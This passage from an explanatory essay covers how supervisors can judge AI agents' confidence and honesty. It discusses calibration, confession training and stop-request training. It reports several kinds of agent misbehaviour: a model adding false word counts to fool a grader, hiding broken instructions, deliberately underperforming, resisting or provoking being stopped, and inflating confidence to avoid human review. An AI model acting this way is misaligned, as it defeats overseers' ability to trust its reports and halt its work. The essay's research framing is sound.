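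Agents also need to express doubt in words, because supervisors usually read sentences rather than percentages. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate how confident hedged sentences sounded, then used the ratings to score the confidence expressed in models' answers. Most models expressed uncertainty poorly, but instructions to hedge when unsure helped. On a test of obscure facts, these instructions reduced GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 0.48 to 0.34 and raised its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.76 to 0.81. Further training of a smaller model also improved both measures.

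These experiments all used questions with a single answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer, which is a step towards what a supervisor needs during a long task.

### Estimates from a model's internal activity

Developers can also estimate an agent's chance of success without asking it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* describes a method that records a model's internal activity each time it chooses an action and averages the recordings over the run. A simple statistical model, trained on earlier runs with known results, then predicts success from the average.

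The researchers tested this with three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the method and from 0.45 to 0.70 for estimates based on the model's output probabilities. A method that tracked how output probabilities changed during the run scored between 0.58 and 0.80, so some of the improvement is possible without looking inside the model.

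Such a score would be harder for an agent to inflate with confident wording, since it doesn't depend on what the agent writes about its work. But the runs lasted at most ten turns, and because each estimate used the whole run, the results don't show whether the method could have warned someone halfway through. The researchers also trained and tested it on the same kinds of task. To use it for rent records, a developer would probably need many earlier merges that someone had checked.

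### Asking when instructions are ambiguous

An agent that recognises an ambiguity can ask about it, but its training may discourage this. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that the dates in a file put the month first. If it earns one point for a correct merge and nothing for a wrong one, guessing earns 0.7 on average. If nobody in the training environment answers questions, asking earns nothing. If someone does answer, and each question loses the agent 0.1 points, asking earns 0.9. The agent should then ask whenever it is less than 90% sure.

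Penalizing mistakes makes asking worthwhile more often. Kalai and colleagues have proposed grading that gives one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence below which the model should abstain. If t is 75%, a mistake loses three points, so guessing at 70% confidence loses 0.2 points on average. If each question still deducts 0.1 points, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 97.5% sure.

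A developer could create training examples by removing a necessary instruction from some tasks and leaving others complete. The agent would score higher if it asked about the missing instruction, but would lose points for asking questions about the complete tasks. Sun and colleagues similarly removed rules from programs' requirements to test AI monitors.

An agent might learn to avoid penalties by asking about everything. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the models that answered "Unknown" had similarly learned to avoid a penalty by giving up on work they could sometimes do. An agent might also ask one vague question, such as "Are you happy with my assumptions?", and treat a "yes" as approval for all of them.

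A good agent would look for the answer before asking. A single entry such as 25/04 would show that the housing file puts the day first. If every payment fell in the first twelve days of the month, the dates alone might not settle the order, and the agent should ask about that file. The penalty for asking a question in training should therefore depend on whether the agent could easily have found the answer and on how long a person takes to reply.

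### When an AI holds back advice

An AI that doesn't know the answer can also withhold its advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do receive. 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions, each first alone and then with a chance to revise their choice. One group received AI advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. Nobody learned which choices were right. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

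| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes held back |
|---|---|---|
| High | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among people with less confidence in their skill was not significant by itself. The "experts" were self-rated, and people's actual accuracy on the tasks did not predict how they responded to the AI's silence.

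Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in it. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes withheld advice accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to lower mental effort. Self-rated experts whose AI held back did report less effort, but the team found that this raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference in the table unexplained.

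The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting it could do no harm. With a fallible agent, the same increase in acceptance might mean that people accept more bad advice too. The researchers also told participants that the AI gave advice when this was likely to help, but they chose at random when it would withhold advice. A supervisor who believed that her agent gave advice when it was likely to help might take that advice more seriously, so developers should make sure that the agent withholds advice when its answers would be weaker.

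### Reporting obstacles and shortcuts

If the same score covers both an agent's work and the honesty of its report, the agent may have a reason to leave out that it skipped a step or worked around an obstacle. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to score the two separately. After a model gives its answer, it writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any ambiguities or difficult judgements. Another model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing that reward.

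OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. From the wording, this appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so a supervisor can't use it to judge how likely a violation is to appear in the confession. If the model broke instructions in half of all cases, it would have hidden about 9% of its violations, but if it broke them in a tenth, it would have hidden 44%.

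One experiment tested training with a scoring model that was easy to fool because it was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words. The trained model learned to add false word counts, such as "(12)", after its sentences, and the scoring model increasingly accepted them. The trained model could have lied about this in its confessions too, but they became more accurate during training and eventually disclosed nearly all of its failures.

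*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because telling the truth is easier. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the scoring model, cheating earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead point to exactly how it cheated, which the scoring model can easily verify. If an honest admission succeeds more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

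This argument works best for deliberate shortcuts. Most missed confessions came from models that had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or hadn't realised they had made a mistake. The housing agent made this kind of error. If the officer had asked for a confession at 14:00, the agent would probably have reported that it had merged the records as instructed, and left the date format off its list of ambiguities.

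Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer people's questions honestly but leave out what they didn't know to ask about. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions appeared to get worse with training. But most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

The method doesn't discourage the misbehaviour itself, because the model keeps any reward it gained by cheating. If developers used confessions to punish the model, they would give it a reason to hide the truth again. Rewarding thoroughness could also produce long lists of trivial doubts, which a busy supervisor would soon stop reading. The software could reduce that problem by first listing the instructions the model broke and any choice that could change the result.

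Training a model to confess could also affect how well it does its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a removable set of extra parameters, which is switched off during that task. Developers can then make the reporting as cautious as they like without changing how the agent does the task.

### Stopping without an argument

An agent can state its confidence accurately and still resist being stopped. Suppose it gets one point for finishing a task and nothing if someone stops it. If it has a 60% chance of success, it loses 0.6 points on average by obeying a stop request. If developers give it 0.6 points for an interrupted run, it has no reason to resist. If they give it a full point, it scores higher on average by being stopped than by working, and might do something alarming to provoke an interruption.

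Developers could avoid both problems by sending stop requests at random times during training and scoring only what the agent does afterwards. The agent would lose points for each further action, except those needed to reach a safe stopping point. Because the timing would be random, the agent couldn't gain by provoking a request.

Such training should apply only to actions, since an agent can stop working and still defend a correct figure. Naveed and Fain showed that instructions can easily change whether a model defends its answers, but they didn't measure whether it would stop acting. A developer who trains an agent to defend its answers would need to check that it hasn't also become harder to stop.

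Asking the agent whether it would stop is a poor test of whether it will. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. When models were asked directly what they would do in a described situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04, and they understated their harmful behaviour. Developers should test stopping by interrupting real runs, including ones in which the agent is about to finish.

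An agent can also be too willing to stop. If it obeyed any text containing the word "stop", a stranger could halt its work by emailing an inbox it was reading, so it has to recognise who is entitled to give the order. Even perfect training can't replace a stop control outside the model, because an order may not reach the model in time.

### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

It is tempting to think that supervision would take care of itself if agents were well calibrated. But calibration is an average, and an average can hide a group of tasks on which the agent does badly. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 files and states 95% confidence in each:

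| Date format | Files | Correct | Wrong | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month first | 900 | 891 | 9 | 95% |
| Day first | 100 | 59 | 41 | 95% |
| All files | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The agent is perfectly calibrated overall, but it gets 41% of the day-first files wrong. Its confidence gives the officer no reason to check those files more closely than the others.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* reports a similar result. For one model's Python tasks, estimates of success based on output probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Estimates from the model's internal activity had a larger calibration error, 0.040, but an AUROC of 0.78. A supervisor choosing which runs to inspect would do much better with the estimates from internal activity.

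An accurate signal of confidence can also fail if earlier signals misled users. In another experiment from *Relying on the Unreliable*, people played 50 rounds of a trivia game, each time deciding whether to trust an AI's answer and then learning whether they had chosen correctly. For one group of 25, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, but the confidence of its wording matched its accuracy in the last 30. This group's scores were still lower in those last 30 rounds. Developers who calibrate an agent after its users have learned to distrust it may therefore see little benefit at first.

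Even an accurate probability leaves out how much harm a mistake would do, which the supervisor often knows better than the agent does.

### Using low confidence to trigger a review

A simple way to use an agent's confidence is to send its work to a person whenever that confidence falls below a threshold. In a test of 2,004 decisions by two older models (Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on four sets of tasks, low confidence was a useful signal for structured question answering but of little value for software engineering. The test was small, so the difference between kinds of task is more reliable than any exact figure.

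Kaddour and colleagues' tests of coding agents suggest the same weakness. For failed tasks, most of the agents' estimates of their chance of success were 70% or higher, so a rule that sent a person only the tasks with lower estimates would have missed most of the failures.

The threshold also gives the agent a new reason to overstate its confidence. Suppose an agent with a 60% chance of success trains with the Brier-based reward, and a person reviews anything below 70%. Claiming 70% lowers the agent's expected reward by only (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01 points. If a review would lower it by more, for example because the reviewer sometimes stops the task before the agent earns its reward, the agent gains by claiming 70%. Developers can prevent this by ensuring that a review never lowers the agent's reward.

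Reviewing only low-confidence files also means nobody finds out how often the others are wrong. The housing officer should therefore check some high-confidence files too, choosing a few from each date format because a small random sample can easily miss rare errors.
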